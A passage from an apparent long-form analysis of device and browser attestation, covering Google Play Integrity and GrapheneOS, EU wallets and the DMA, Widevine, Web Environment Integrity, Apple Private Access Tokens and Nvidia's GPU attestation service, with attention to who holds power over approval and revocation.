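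Intel has since removed the launch enclave and the code for managing the list of signers from its developer kit, according to the release notes for version 2.28. It expects to end updates for its SGX software on Windows by the end of 2026, while support on Linux continues, according to other Intel release notes.

The different treatment of servers and PCs probably reflects what their buyers could demand. Intel said it had dropped EPID from newer server processors because data-centre customers preferred DCAP, which gave them more control and made them less reliant on Intel. Those customers buy processors in large numbers and have an alternative, since AMD offers its own technology for protecting whole virtual machines from a cloud operator. Intel's competing product, Trust Domain Extensions, does not require the special software that, according to Gloria Z, developers had to write for SGX.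 People who watched 4K discs on a PC had much less influence. According to What Hi-Fi?'s *Intel discontinues support for UHD Blu-ray discs in its newest PC chips*, the change would probably affect few users because relatively few PCs had a disc drive.

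## Google's Play Integrity and the operating systems it excludes

Android apps can check a phone in two ways. With hardware key attestation, the phone signs a report about its operating system, and the app's developer decides which systems to accept. With Play Integrity, Google assesses the phone and tells the developer whether it meets Google's standards. An app that requires Google's approval will not work on an independent version of Android, however secure that version is.

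Android's core is open source, so anyone may create an independent version and install it on a phone that allows this. The core does not include the Play Store or Google's other apps. A-SIT Plus, an Austrian developer of identity software, calls phones "GMS-certified" if they launched with a licence to ship these apps and passed Google's tests.

### Letting the app's developer choose

When an Android phone starts, read-only code checks the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system, and the bootloader checks the system's signature. The result is "verified" if the system is signed with the manufacturer's key. It is "self-signed" if the owner has installed another developer's key and locked the bootloader again. It is "unverified" if the bootloader is unlocked, because an unlocked bootloader would also start altered software.

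An app's developer can get this result in signed form. The developer's server sends a nonce, and the app has the phone's protected hardware create a new pair of keys. The hardware returns a certificate containing the public key, the nonce, the result of the startup check, the date of the latest security patches and a fingerprint of the key that signed the operating system. Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* tells developers to check the certificate on a server, because a compromised phone might accept a false report.

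The developer can then accept any operating system whose signing key it trusts. GrapheneOS, an independent version of Android, publishes a key fingerprint for each of the 21 Google Pixel models on its list. GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide* asks developers to accept a "self-signed" phone if its fingerprint matches one of these. A bank that trusts GrapheneOS's developers can accept their key once per model instead of approving every software release.

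Google still has a large part in attestation on Android phones. Phones that launched with Google's apps and Android 7 or later generally have attestation keys under Google's root, and they keep those keys when the owner installs another operating system. Other manufacturers may create their own root, but Google knows of none that has. Google also publishes the list of revoked keys. In 2026 it moved phones that get their certificates online to a new root. Developers who checked attestations themselves had to add the new root to their servers, or their checks would reject genuine phones.

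### Google's verdicts

Play Integrity spares developers this work. Google introduced it in February 2022 to replace an older service, SafetyNet, which it shut down in January 2025. The app requests a check, Google's servers assess the phone, and the developer receives a verdict with up to three labels for the device. Google's *Integrity verdicts* defines them as follows for Android 13 and later:

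- Basic integrity requires an attestation key under Google's root. The bootloader may be unlocked, and Google makes no promises about the phone's security.
- Device integrity requires a certified phone with a locked bootloader and a certified system from its manufacturer.
- Strong integrity requires device integrity and security updates from the past year.

App developers receive only the device label unless they ask for the others. GrapheneOS cannot get the device or strong label by improving its software. Its developers pointed out in a comment on LWN, a Linux news site, that Google signs the verdicts, so they cannot change a failing one.

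Certification covers more than security. According to Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices*, a certified phone runs predictable software, has passed hundreds of compatibility tests, follows Android's security and permissions model, and shipped with Play Protect, Google's anti-malware software. A phone maker selling a system without Google's software therefore could not qualify, even if the system passed every security test.

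The verdict also shows the developer whether the app matches a version on Google Play and whether the user got it there. Any Android developer can make up to 10,000 requests a day, but only those who publish on Google Play can ask for a higher limit. A large bank that distributed its app only through another store would have trouble relying on the service.

| Power | Key attestation | Play Integrity |
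|---|---|---|
| Issuing device keys | Google, on certified phones | Google, on certified phones |
| Approving software | The app's developer | Google, through certification |
| Revoking keys | Google | Google |
| Running the verifier | The app's developer | Google |
| Setting the terms of access | Google, which publishes its roots and revocation list | Google, with a daily limit and better terms for apps on Google Play |

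Apple's counterpart is App Attest. An app on an iPhone creates a key in the phone's protected hardware, and Apple certifies that the key belongs to a genuine copy of the app on a genuine Apple device. The developer's server can then check the certificate and later signatures itself. The blog devtake notes that App Attest accepts only systems that Apple has signed. This changes little for iPhone owners because Apple does not let them install another operating system. Google's verdict has more effect on competition because Pixel owners can replace the operating system but lose access to apps when they do.

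### Keys that need renewing

Manufacturers used to put attestation keys in phones at the factory, and a phone could use its key for years unless Google revoked it. If a key leaked, Google had to either let forgers use it or revoke it and cut off the honest owners whose phones depended on it.

*Upgrading Android Attestation* (Bires, 2022) describes a replacement. Each phone generates a permanent key pair whose private key never leaves the protected hardware. The manufacturer sends the public key to Google. When the phone first goes online, it creates a batch of attestation keys and signs a request with its permanent key. Google checks the signature and certifies the new keys. The certificates generally last up to two months, after which the phone must request new ones.

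Manufacturers can also vouch for their phones with their own signing key. To do so, they must first pass an audit of their factory's physical security, their certificate system and their plans for handling incidents, according to design documents from the Android Open Source Project. Google introduced online provisioning as an option in Android 12, and phones that launch with Android 16 support only that method.

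The change makes attestation safer because factories no longer have to guard a stock of private keys, and Google can revoke one phone's key without affecting others. The phone gives each app a different key, and Google divides the work between servers so that it cannot trace an attestation key to the phone that requested it.

Google now has to keep approving a phone after its sale. Bires says one purpose of the new system is to let Google stop issuing certificates to phones with compromised software. If Google did this to a particular model, phones of that model would run out of valid certificates within about two months. The privacy protections would not prevent this, because the server that receives a renewal request has to identify the phone to check that it is genuine. To cut off a phone with a factory key, Google would have had to put the key on a public revocation list.

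A phone running GrapheneOS still depends on Google to renew its attestation keys. GrapheneOS sends the renewal requests to Google through its own proxy, which cannot read the keys, according to a forum thread titled *Attestation key provisioning server choice precisions for the noob that I am*.

### GrapheneOS and the apps that reject it

GrapheneOS's *Releases* describes the system as focused on security and privacy, and lists only Pixel devices. Google makes these devices and certifies them with its own software installed. If an owner replaces that software with GrapheneOS, the hardware stays the same and the bootloader can be locked again, but the phone loses Play Integrity's device label.

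In 2026 some GrapheneOS users found that they could no longer control their cars through Volkswagen's app. Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026) quotes an email in which Volkswagen's support staff explained that the app relies on "certified Android standards" and does not support systems such as GrapheneOS. According to devtake, GrapheneOS keeps a list of apps that reject it, which includes the Australian government's myGov and Brazil's gov.br.

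GrapheneOS's developers argue that the policy has little to do with security. They complain that Play Integrity passes phones that have gone years without security patches but rejects GrapheneOS, which they consider far more secure. In their view, GrapheneOS is rejected because it lacks a licence for Google's apps, so apps that use Play Integrity to exclude it are enforcing Google's business interests.

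Google's definitions support much of the complaint about patches. The device label sets no limit on the age of a phone's last update. The strong label has required a recent update only since May 2025, and only on Android 13 and later. Google estimated that this rule would reduce strong verdicts on those versions by about 14.5%. A phone that lost the strong label because of the rule could keep the device label, which developers receive by default. So a certified phone with two-year-old patches can pass a check that an up-to-date GrapheneOS phone fails. The complaint does not hold for apps that require the strong label on Android 13 and later.

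Google promotes Play Integrity as protection against tampered apps, unauthorised access and risky devices. Certification gives a bank some assurance about systems it has not examined. *AttestLens* (MacDonald and Herwig, 2026) reports Google's claim that apps using Play Integrity's features see 80% less unauthorised use. But that figure does not show how much of the unauthorised use came from phones with a locked bootloader and an independent operating system. Key attestation could distinguish those phones from the rest.

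Both methods are vulnerable to leaked factory keys until Google revokes them. Google says it typically does so within several days of discovering a leak, but revocation can take longer, partly because Google considers how many phones it would affect. GrapheneOS recommends that apps also remember each phone's key and check for it on later visits, so that a key stolen from a different phone would not be enough.

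Google also answers that Play Integrity does not block anyone, since each developer decides what to do with the verdict. Anderson expected Microsoft to say much the same about Disney and Linux. Instead of blocking less trusted phones, Google suggests, developers can ask for extra verification or group the phones' owners together on the same game server. But a developer who wants to accept GrapheneOS and still reject other uncertified systems cannot do so with Google's labels alone. The developer also needs key attestation, which the Swiss financial apps Yuh and Swissquote have added for GrapheneOS users.

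A GrapheneOS user whose app stops working can ask the app's developer to do the same. Google offers a button in the Play Store for fixing certification problems, but for test phones that fail, it advises developers to install the factory software and lock the bootloader, which would mean removing GrapheneOS.

### How common the check is

Most apps do not use Play Integrity. MacDonald and Herwig searched the code of 125,421 apps from Google Play in April 2025 and found that roughly 90% contained neither Play Integrity nor SafetyNet. Play Integrity appeared in about 9% of apps with at least a million downloads and in 2.5% of apps with "bank" in their package name (321 of 12,847).

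An app that contains attestation code does not necessarily block any users. Over a thousand of the banking apps contained only SafetyNet, which no longer worked. MacDonald and Herwig infer that these apps either never depended on the check for anything important or let users in when it failed.

Developers may also include Play Integrity without choosing to. Of the 7,334 apps that MacDonald and Herwig examined more closely, over 30% had it only in code from other companies. Much of this code came from Google's Firebase login tools and from reCAPTCHA, Google's service for telling people from bots. When a GrapheneOS user complains to such a developer, the developer may not know that the app contains the check.

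The low averages matter little to someone who needs one particular app, and a government's identity app can't be swapped for another the way a game can. The study provides little evidence about Europe's identity apps, because it found government apps by searching for package names that begin with "gov." and about 82% of them were American.

### Government wallets and age checks

EU countries are introducing digital identity wallets, apps for storing official documents and proving things such as one's age. Waag's *European digital ID wallets are a gift to Google and Apple* reports that the Dutch and Italian wallets use Play Integrity unconditionally. Waag, a Dutch organisation that campaigns for public control of technology, says the EU's technical framework only recommends Google's attestation, but that Italy has treated it as mandatory. Switzerland, which is outside the EU, dropped Play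 Integrity over concerns about data protection, sovereignty and freedom of choice, and uses Android's key attestation instead.

The EU's software has drawn similar complaints. According to Consumer Rights Wiki, in February 2025 users asked the developers of the EU's Android wallet app to remove Play Integrity, which they said shut out GrapheneOS, LineageOS and some older phones. In July 2025 critics objected that the EU's age-verification app required an iPhone or a Google-approved Android phone.

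A government has good reason to want attestation, because a thief who copied the key behind a digital identity card could use the card from another phone. Google's *Implement hardware-backed attestation for digital credentials* explains that key attestation can show an issuer that the key is locked in protected hardware and cannot be copied. The issuer does not need a Play Integrity verdict for that. It might also want to know whether the operating system could misuse the key without copying it, but Switzerland's choice suggests that it can judge this from the startup check and the system's signing key. Both proofs lead back to a root that Google holds.

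### Unified Attestation

In 2026 several European companies proposed Unified Attestation, which heise online's *Paying without Google* describes as an open-source replacement for Play Integrity on phones without Google's services. The German phone maker Volla leads the consortium. The other members are Iodé from France, Apostrophy from Switzerland and Murena, which develops /e/OS.

The project addresses a real difficulty with key attestation. Few banks would vet every reputable version of Android for a small number of customers, but a shared service could examine the systems once and give every bank its findings in the same format.

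GrapheneOS rejected the idea and called on app developers to boycott it, as PiunikaWeb's *GrapheneOS calls on privacy-focused app developers to boycott European Unified Attestation* (2026) reported in March. In a social media post, GrapheneOS accused Volla, Murena and Iodé of building a centralised system that permits their own products and forbids others. It added that the system depends on Android's key attestation and makes nothing new possible. GrapheneOS does not want competitors to be able to veto which apps its users can run, and has threatened to sue if the project harms it.

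Open-source code would let outsiders see how Unified Attestation performs its checks, but the objection is about who approves the operating systems. If the consortium's members decide, a rival would depend on them for approval as it now depends on Google. Published criteria, a deadline for decisions and an appeal to someone outside the consortium would make this much fairer. GrapheneOS would still prefer that developers accept its keys directly. That avoids a new gatekeeper, but each bank would have to do work that a shared list would save.

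### What the EU has required of Google

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules for very large technology platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. Article 6(7) requires Google to let other companies use the same Android features as its own services, free of charge. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission specified what this means for AI assistants. According to its *Alphabet specification proceedings*, the decision covers 11 features, such as waking an assistant by voice or letting it operate other apps. Attestation is not one of them, so the decision does not oblige Google to give GrapheneOS a passing verdict.

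For five of the features, the decision lets Google exclude assistants that don't meet certain privacy, security and integrity standards. Google may not add commercial conditions, independent bodies will take part in certification, and each assessment must finish within four weeks. But Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, notes that Google's parent company, Alphabet, approves those bodies, can revoke a certification and appoints the body that hears appeals. Alphabet can also temporarily suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause immediate harm. The EU has thus given Google a new power to approve or reject its competitors, though with more safeguards than Play Integrity has.

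In *DMA* (2026), the Free Software Foundation Europe had argued for a quite different decision, under which developers would not need a Google account or any agreement with Google to use Android's features. Alphabet objects to the decision from the other side, and asked the EU's General Court on 28 September 2026 to annul it in full or in part, according to Digital Policy Alert.

Waag considers Play Integrity a clear violation of the DMA. The law lets a gatekeeper take measures to protect the integrity of its operating system, but only if they are "strictly necessary and proportionate". This resembles the rule Bechtold proposed, and Google could likewise present a commercial motive as a security concern. Google would have to explain why it needs to reject a system whose signing key and patch date it can already check. It could reply that the law regulates access to Android's features and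 does not oblige Google to vouch for another developer's system.

The Commission has not shown which argument it favours. When a GrapheneOS user complained about Play Integrity, the Commission's DMA team thanked them and promised to take the information into account, according to the user's post, *I complained to the European Comission Digital Markets Act Team*. The Commission fined Alphabet €430 million on 23 July 2026 for a different practice, restricting how app developers could steer customers to offers outside Google Play, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission fined Alphabet EUR 430 million*.

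A ruling against Google might not help GrapheneOS users, because a bank could still accept only certified phones. In a thread titled *It might actually be over*, GrapheneOS's developers concede that they cannot realistically persuade governments to forbid this. They want regulators to set the security standard and let any operating system apply for approval. That would take the decision away from Google, although a small project would still have to pay for any tests the regulator required.

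### How Huawei lost Google's approval

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put the Chinese company Huawei on its Entity List, so American companies needed a licence to supply it with technology. Google could no longer certify new Huawei phones or provide its apps for them, though a temporary licence let Google keep supporting models already on sale. Huawei launched the Mate 30 that September without the Play Store.

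Google explained in February 2020 that it considered the new models uncertified because they had been unable to go through its security review. Apps that required a certified phone would therefore reject them, without Google having to find a fault in the phones or revoke a key. The US government had acted for national security and foreign policy reasons, citing alleged violations of its sanctions on Iran. Those reasons were unrelated to whether anyone had tampered with a customer's phone.

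Huawei needed the US government to change its decision before it could regain certification. Better software would not have been enough, and Huawei's customers had no say. Most of Google's services were already unavailable in China, so the loss mainly hurt Huawei's sales abroad. Huawei developed its own app store and services, including an attestation service called Safety Detect, which lets apps check for altered or vulnerable phones. But app developers outside China had to decide whether Huawei's remaining customers justified adding a second check.

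The order largely spared people who already owned a Huawei phone. A similar order today could affect existing owners much sooner if it also barred Google from renewing attestation certificates. Phones without factory keys, even those bought years earlier, would then start to fail attestation within about two months.

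## Attestation of web browsers

A browser sends each website its name, its version and the type of computer it runs on, but users can falsify these details, as Schoen described. Google has since worked on several ways for websites to get proof. Its video protection software limits which browsers can play films from the large streaming services. A 2023 proposal would have let any website request an attestation, but Google withdrew it after protests. In 2026 Google introduced a check in which some visitors verify themselves with a phone.

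### Widevine and the licence to play films

Streaming services encrypt films so that subscribers cannot easily copy them. Browsers once played these films through plugins such as Adobe Flash, but browser developers could not control the plugins' security. In 2017 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops standards for the web, published a replacement called Encrypted Media Extensions. It gives web pages a common way to use a decryption module in the browser, but does not specify which module. *The End of Indie Web Browsers*, by the developer Samuel Maddock, lists most browsers, including Chrome, Firefox, Opera and Brave, as using Google's module, Widevine. Apple's Safari uses Apple's own module, FairPlay.

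Nobody may use or distribute Widevine without a separate agreement with Google. A developer with an agreement must also have Google certify the browser's signing keys, one for testing and one for the finished product. The developer then signs the browser with the certified key. When someone plays a film, Widevine can report whether the signature is intact, and the streaming service can withhold the decryption key if it is not. This stops people from altering a browser to save the decrypted film, but it also requires a new browser to have Google's approval before it can play the film.

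Maddock had spent two years on Metastream, an open-source browser that let people in different places watch the same video in sync. Each viewer's browser played its own copy, and Metastream sent only the timing information between them. He applied for a licence to use Widevine, Google's digital rights management (DRM, or copy protection) system, and waited four months. Google replied only after another browser company had contacted someone at Widevine on his behalf, and it rejected his application. In April 2019 he wrote in *I tried creating a web browser, and Google blocked me* that Google "won't allow DRM in an open source project".

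That cannot be the whole explanation, since Firefox and Brave are also open source and Google had licensed Widevine to both. Brave had complained of delays too, and its co-founder Brian Bondy said that small browsers were "at the mercy of Google" and that Google had given no reason for stalling. Maddock's later list of affected projects includes three others that had received no answer.

Maddock had few alternatives. Microsoft's module, PlayReady, had a published timetable of 22 days but required a $10,000 advance, and he found no open licensing for FairPlay. The W3C standard allowed him to write his own module, but he would have had to persuade Netflix and the other services to trust it. He could also turn Metastream into a browser extension, but it would have fewer features and he would have to distribute it through Google's Chrome Web Store. He published his emails with Google and asked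 readers for help. On 4 April he reported that Widevine had not replied further.

W3C members could have limited this kind of control, but they narrowly rejected a rule against abusing US copyright law to suppress competition, according to Boing Boing's *How DRM has permitted Google to have an "open source" browser* (2019). Until then, anyone had been free to implement a W3C standard. Anyone can still implement this one, but a browser without an accepted module will not play the films.

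### Web Environment Integrity

Widevine affects only protected video, but in April 2023 four Google engineers proposed attestation for websites in general in the *Web Environment Integrity Explainer* (Wiser, Benko and colleagues, 2023). They wanted to help websites detect bots that click on advertisements, post fake reviews or try stolen passwords. Websites often do this by fingerprinting, which means collecting details such as a computer's fonts and screen size until the combination is nearly unique. Fingerprinting also lets companies track people across the web, and browsers increasingly try to prevent it. The engineers hoped that a signed statement with very little detail could replace fingerprinting.

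A web page would ask for an attestation and supply a hash of its request, so that nobody could reuse the result for a different request. An attester would examine the device and return a signed token containing the hash and its verdict. The website's server would check the token before deciding what to do.

The attester would usually be the company behind the operating system. The engineers planned to start with Android, and their example of an attester's name was "Google Play". The token would contain the attester's name and its verdict on whether the device was trustworthy, but never a unique device number. The engineers had not decided whether the token should also identify the browser.

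Attesters would have to offer the same terms to every browser that met certain baseline requirements. But Wiser and colleagues acknowledged that websites might still exclude whole operating systems, or particular browsers if the token identified them. They suggested a safeguard called a holdback, in which some devices that could attest would act as if they couldn't when visiting certain websites.

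### How large a holdback would have to be

Suppose an online shop has a million genuine visitors a month. Of these, 990,000 have devices that can attest, and 10,000 use something else, such as an independent operating system. The shop earns 5 cents from each visitor. It would save $2,000 a month in fraud by blocking everyone without an attestation token.

If a is the share of genuine visitors whose devices can attest and h is the holdback, the share who arrive without a token is

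1 − a(1 − h).

| Holdback | Genuine visitors blocked | Lost earnings | Net effect of blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | $500 | $1,500 gain |
| 1% | 19,900 | $995 | $1,005 gain |
| 5% | 59,500 | $2,975 | $975 loss |
| 10% | 109,000 | $5,450 | $3,450 loss |

Without a holdback, the shop can profitably block the 10,000 people whose devices cannot attest. With a 10% holdback, it would also turn away 99,000 customers with approved devices, because it cannot tell the two groups apart. Blocking stops being profitable once the holdback exceeds about 3%. The proposers mentioned 5% or 10% as possible sizes, and either would be enough here. But if blocking saved the shop $10,000 a month, the holdback would have to be about 19%, so no single percentage would protect users on every website.

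The holdback also protects fraudsters, who can decline to send a token. Wiser raised this problem on a mailing list for Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome is built, in the discussion under his *Intent to Prototype* (2023). Companies that sell fraud protection had told his team that a holdback would make attestation less valuable to them. Rick Byers, one of the people who approve new Chromium features, answered that any browser too old or too new to attest would create the same difficulty. He suggested starting with a large holdback and reducing it only while there was no evidence of harm.

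Websites could still use the tokens to estimate how much of their traffic was fraudulent, or to let visitors with a token skip a puzzle that everyone else had to solve. People with unapproved systems could then get in by solving the puzzle.

### Objections and withdrawal

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, opposed the proposal on the principle that no single party should decide which devices and browsers may use the web. Mozilla (2026) later wrote that users would have lost control to the attester, which would choose the acceptable devices and operating systems, and to each website, which would choose the acceptable software. Mozilla argued that building a new browser would become virtually impossible if websites adopted lists of approved browsers.

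The digital rights group EFF doubted in *WEI?* that the holdback would work. Many websites might accept losing the held-back visitors, or tell them to reset their browser data until they got a token. In the example above, if all 99,000 held-back visitors reset once and 10% were held back again, only 9,900 would still lack a token. The shop would then be in the same position as with a 1% holdback, and blocking would be profitable.

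EFF also pointed out that Google had a conflict of interest in choosing the holdback percentage. A small holdback would mean more authenticated ad clicks, which Google could sell at a higher price, while a large one would mainly help people who wanted to build competing browsers.

EFF acknowledged some truth in the claimed benefits but objected to burdening every user with a website's fraud problem. People can currently protect themselves by sending a website false but plausible details about their device. Under the proposal, they could refuse to attest but could no longer give a false answer, an ability Schoen's owner override was meant to preserve.

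Some objections came from people close to Chrome. Chris Palmer, who had recently left the team, urged the engineers to retract the proposal and predicted that publishers would reject browsers that support extensions, such as ad blockers. According to the explainer, a browser with extensions, or even a modified browser, could still request attestation. But the engineers had not ruled out naming the browser in the token, which would let a publisher accept only browsers without extensions.

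Wiser replied that he shared the concern about websites controlling their users. He wrote that letting people browse without attestation was an explicit goal, and that the holdback might be the way to enforce it. Byers said in late July that he would not approve the proposal in its current form.

By September 2023 the engineers had given up on the holdback. According to the minutes of a W3C meeting, *Fighting Fraud without Fingerprinting* (2023), Google's Philipp Pfeiffenberger said feedback had made clear that the holdback did not go far enough. Neither browsers nor users had an incentive to maintain it, and users could override it. Someone with an approved device gains nothing from the holdback, even though it protects other people. Pfeiffenberger said Google was no longer exploring the proposal for the web.

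Google announced the withdrawal on 2 November in *Increasing trust for embedded media* (2023). It planned a narrower test on Android phones with Google's software, for video and audio that apps show in an embedded web page. The media provider would receive a verdict on the device and the app. Google said it had no plans to extend this to browsers.

### A phone to prove you are human

Google already had another way to check visitors, its reCAPTCHA service, which asks people to pick out traffic lights in a grid of photographs. Google says the service has protected "millions of sites". In April 2026 Google made reCAPTCHA part of a larger product, Google Cloud Fraud Defense, and presented a new challenge that uses a QR code, as heise online's *Instead of picture puzzles* reported.

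A visitor on a computer scans the code with a phone, and the phone performs the verification in its TEE. A visitor on a phone presses a button instead. Google says it introduced this separate step because bots and click farms, where people are paid to solve puzzles, sometimes get past the older challenges.

An Android phone needs version 25.41.30 or later of Google Play services, the background software that Google supplies to certified phones. For iPhones, Google's developer documentation requires iOS 16, while Google's *Troubleshoot reCAPTCHA Mobile Verification* also allows iOS 15, in some cases with an extra app. PiunikaWeb (2026) found an archived help page from October 2025, before the April launch, that already required a slightly earlier version of Play services.

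The website's owner has to enable the QR challenge, and Android Authority reported that it appears when reCAPTCHA suspects unusual activity. In August 2026 Google's help page still described the challenge as experimental. A visitor who cannot complete it can press a button for a picture or audio challenge. A March version of the page did not mention these alternatives.

In May 2026, GrapheneOS, the independent version of Android that Play Integrity rejects, argued that control over reCAPTCHA lets Google require an iPhone or a certified Android phone for "an enormous amount of the web", according to Android Authority's *GrapheneOS says Google is making life harder for rival operating systems* (2026). Google asks for Play services in its instructions but does not mention certification. GrapheneOS users can install Play services as an ordinary app without special privileges, and the check worked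 for them in May, as Wexler reported in *Apple and Google are bringing hardware attestation to the web*. GrapheneOS worries that Google could tighten the rules later. People who avoid Google's software altogether already fail the check.

EFF called the new check every bit as bad as Web Environment Integrity. It is less restrictive in that Google verifies the phone and not the browser on the computer, so someone using a home-made browser on Linux can pass with an iPhone. But it adds a requirement, because that person has to own a suitable phone.

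For now, the picture and audio challenges let people in without an attestation, as the holdback was supposed to do. They share the holdback's weakness, because bots can choose them too. Mozilla says that bots now solve such puzzles faster and more reliably than people. The more often bots do so, the more reason Google and website owners will have to remove the challenges. A visitor without a suitable phone would then have to ask the website's owner for another way in, while Google would still run the check and set its requirements.

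### Apple's Private Access Tokens

In 2022, Apple introduced Private Access Tokens, a more private form of attestation developed with the internet company Cloudflare. They let a website check that a visitor has an approved Apple device without learning which one. The tokens use Privacy Pass, a protocol that began as a way to spare users of the anonymous browser Tor from repeated puzzles.

The system separates the attester, which examines the device, from the issuer, which signs tokens. A blind signature keeps the issuer from recognising a token later. In one common version, the issuer has a public key (N, e) and a private key d, chosen so that raising a number to the power e and then to the power d, modulo N, gives back the original number. The device prepares a token m, picks a random number r and sends

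b = m · r^e mod N.

The issuer returns b^d, which equals m^d · r mod N. The device divides by r to get m^d, a valid signature on a token that the issuer has never seen. A website can check the signature, but even if it shows the token to the issuer, the two cannot work out which device requested it.

Each device gets a limited number of tokens, and each token works once, so a bot operator who wants a thousand times as many tokens needs roughly a thousand times as many devices. Mozilla praises both the privacy and the limit, but objects that a token still shows that the visitor's device follows Apple's rules about acceptable software. Someone who cannot get a token, such as a Linux PC user, remains anonymous but has to pass whatever other check the website offers. Direct Anonymous Attestation had the same limitation on PCs.

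Apple also could not simply invite many other companies to vouch for users. According to Mozilla, the attester and the issuer can track people if they collude, so the design needs a few parties that users can trust to stay separate. Wiser and colleagues objected that the tokens hide so much that websites cannot inform the attester when it has approved a bot or rejected a person, which makes its mistakes hard to correct.

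Mozilla's proposed alternative, Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), does not need device attestation. Mozilla began sketching it with Cloudflare, the Chrome team and others at a W3C workshop in May 2026. Under PACT, a website can stop mass abuse by limiting how much each visitor does, without knowing what software they run. The limit only has to be tied to something that is hard to obtain in bulk, such as a paid subscription or a phone number.

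A VPN company, for instance, could give each subscriber a few anonymous endorsements. The subscriber's browser would exchange one for a credential containing a hidden counter, which websites could raise after good behaviour and lower after abuse. A website would learn that one of the companies it trusts had endorsed the visitor, but not which one. It would therefore have to give every newcomer the same initial access, limited to what it would allow a visitor endorsed by the least reliable company on its list. Visitors without an endorsement could still solve a puzzle or create an account.

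PACT would not help a streaming service prevent copying, because that depends on the user's software. PACT is also unfinished. Mozilla acknowledges that websites might accept endorsements from only a few well-known companies, which would become gatekeepers themselves.

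## Nvidia's attestation service for data-centre GPUs

A customer who rents GPUs in the cloud has to put its data on someone else's machines. A hospital might send patient records, and an AI developer might upload a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which a competitor could copy. Encryption protects the files in transit and on disk, but the GPU normally has to decrypt them to compute with them. Nvidia's confidential computing turns the GPU into a trusted execution environment (TEE) whose contents the cloud company should not be able to read. Attestation lets the customer check that a genuine GPU is running in this mode before sending anything secret.

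### What a confidential GPU protects

Nvidia first offered the feature on its Hopper GPUs, such as the H100. It works only alongside an Intel or AMD processor that isolates the customer's virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) from the cloud company. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on keys and encrypt the data they exchange. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), this setup protects prompts, generated text and model weights in the processor, in the GPU's memory and on the connections between them.

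The customer needs one attestation from the processor, covering the virtual machine and the software the customer loaded, and another from the GPU, covering the chip and Nvidia's firmware and driver. Nvidia therefore does not control which model or program the customer runs, whereas Intel's launch control required every enclave's author to get Intel's approval.

Much of the system is secret. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how it works on an H100 from patents, open-source driver code and experiments. They found that the driver and the GPU encrypt the contents of their commands but leave most of the metadata readable. A malicious cloud company could use this metadata to follow the GPU's activity and perhaps to repeat or reorder commands. A GPU with this weakness can still pass attestation. Gu and colleagues reported the problem to Nvidia.

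### From the GPU's key to a verdict

A customer who rents an H100 can ask the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) to check it. Nvidia burns a unique device identity key into each chip during manufacturing. Gu and colleagues conclude that only one security processor inside the GPU can read this key. Customers still have to trust that nobody kept a copy at the factory.

When the GPU starts, it derives an attestation key from a built-in secret and measurements of its firmware. The device identity key signs the attestation key's certificate. Three more certificates, for the provisioner, the model and Nvidia's root, sit above the certificates for these two keys. The driver supplies the upper three, but a careful verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy, since a compromised driver could supply a false one.

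The customer's software sends the GPU a nonce. The GPU returns a signed report containing 64 measurement records and the versions of its driver and VBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU. The software forwards the report and certificates to NRAS, which carries out these checks:

1. It verifies the report's signature and follows the certificates to Nvidia's root. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists an error for any chain that does not belong to Nvidia's certificate system.
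2. It asks Nvidia's certificate-status service, known as OCSP after the protocol it uses, whether each certificate is valid, revoked or unknown.
3. It fetches the reference values for that driver and VBIOS from Nvidia's Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) service. These are signed files, so NRAS also checks their signatures and certificates.
4. It compares the measurements with the reference values and returns a signed token. The token contains an overall result, true or false, and detailed findings for each GPU.

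The customer can then release the decryption keys for the data, or refuse to use the GPU.

| Power | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Issuing device keys | Nvidia |
| Approving software | Nvidia for the GPU's firmware and driver; the customer for the programs in the virtual machine |
| Revoking keys | Nvidia |
| Running the verifier | Nvidia for NRAS; the customer or another company for other verifiers |
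| Setting the terms of access | Nvidia, through licences and API keys |

### Revoked GPUs and expiring reference values

If Nvidia revokes a GPU's certificate, its troubleshooting guide recommends that the user stop using the GPU and replace it. Nvidia can also revoke the certificate behind the reference values for a particular driver or VBIOS. The guide describes that version as "no longer usable", and the user has to install another. The verdict can include the reason for a revocation. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* also provides for a warning when a certificate is on hold, a status that an issuer can normally reverse.

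Reference values can also stop working without being revoked, because their certificates expire. In a sample verdict published by Intel (2026), the GPU's certificates expire in 9999, but those for the driver's and VBIOS's reference values expire in late 2027. Nvidia's troubleshooting page lists expired certificates among the causes of failed attestation. Nvidia therefore has to renew its signatures on reference values from time to time, or customers will have to move to newer software. Google has similar control over Android phones that must renew their attestation certificates.

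Nvidia could let customers add another root. According to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, its ConnectX-9 network cards carry an Nvidia certificate chain but have spare slots for a customer's own. Customers cannot add a chain to Nvidia's external root-of-trust chips, which are separate components that help to check firmware, according to the same product documentation (Nvidia, 2026). If GPUs had such slots, a data-centre owner could inspect its GPUs and vouch for them even after Nvidia had revoked their certificates. The owner would still need reference values from Nvidia, because outsiders cannot examine most of the firmware.

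### Checking a GPU without NRAS

Nvidia's *Integration Options* describes two alternatives to the company's remote service: a local verifier, and customer-managed attestation with a product called Trust Outpost. Intel's Trust Authority can also check Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs together.

| Option | Who checks the GPU | What it still needs from Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| NRAS | Nvidia | The online verifier, reference values and certificate status |
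| Local verifier | The customer | Reference values and certificate status |
| Trust Outpost | The customer | An agreement, the software, and reference values and certificate status to store |
| Intel Trust Authority, standard method | Nvidia, at Intel's request | The same as NRAS |
| Intel Trust Authority, local method | Intel | Reference values and certificate status |

All five also depend on the key and certificates that Nvidia put in the GPU.

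Nvidia advertises the local verifier as having "zero network dependencies after setup", but rates its network dependency as "medium" in the same comparison. The customer can load reference values from a file, but a saved certificate status goes out of date if Nvidia later revokes the certificate. Gu and colleagues describe the verifier sending several requests to Nvidia's status service during a check.

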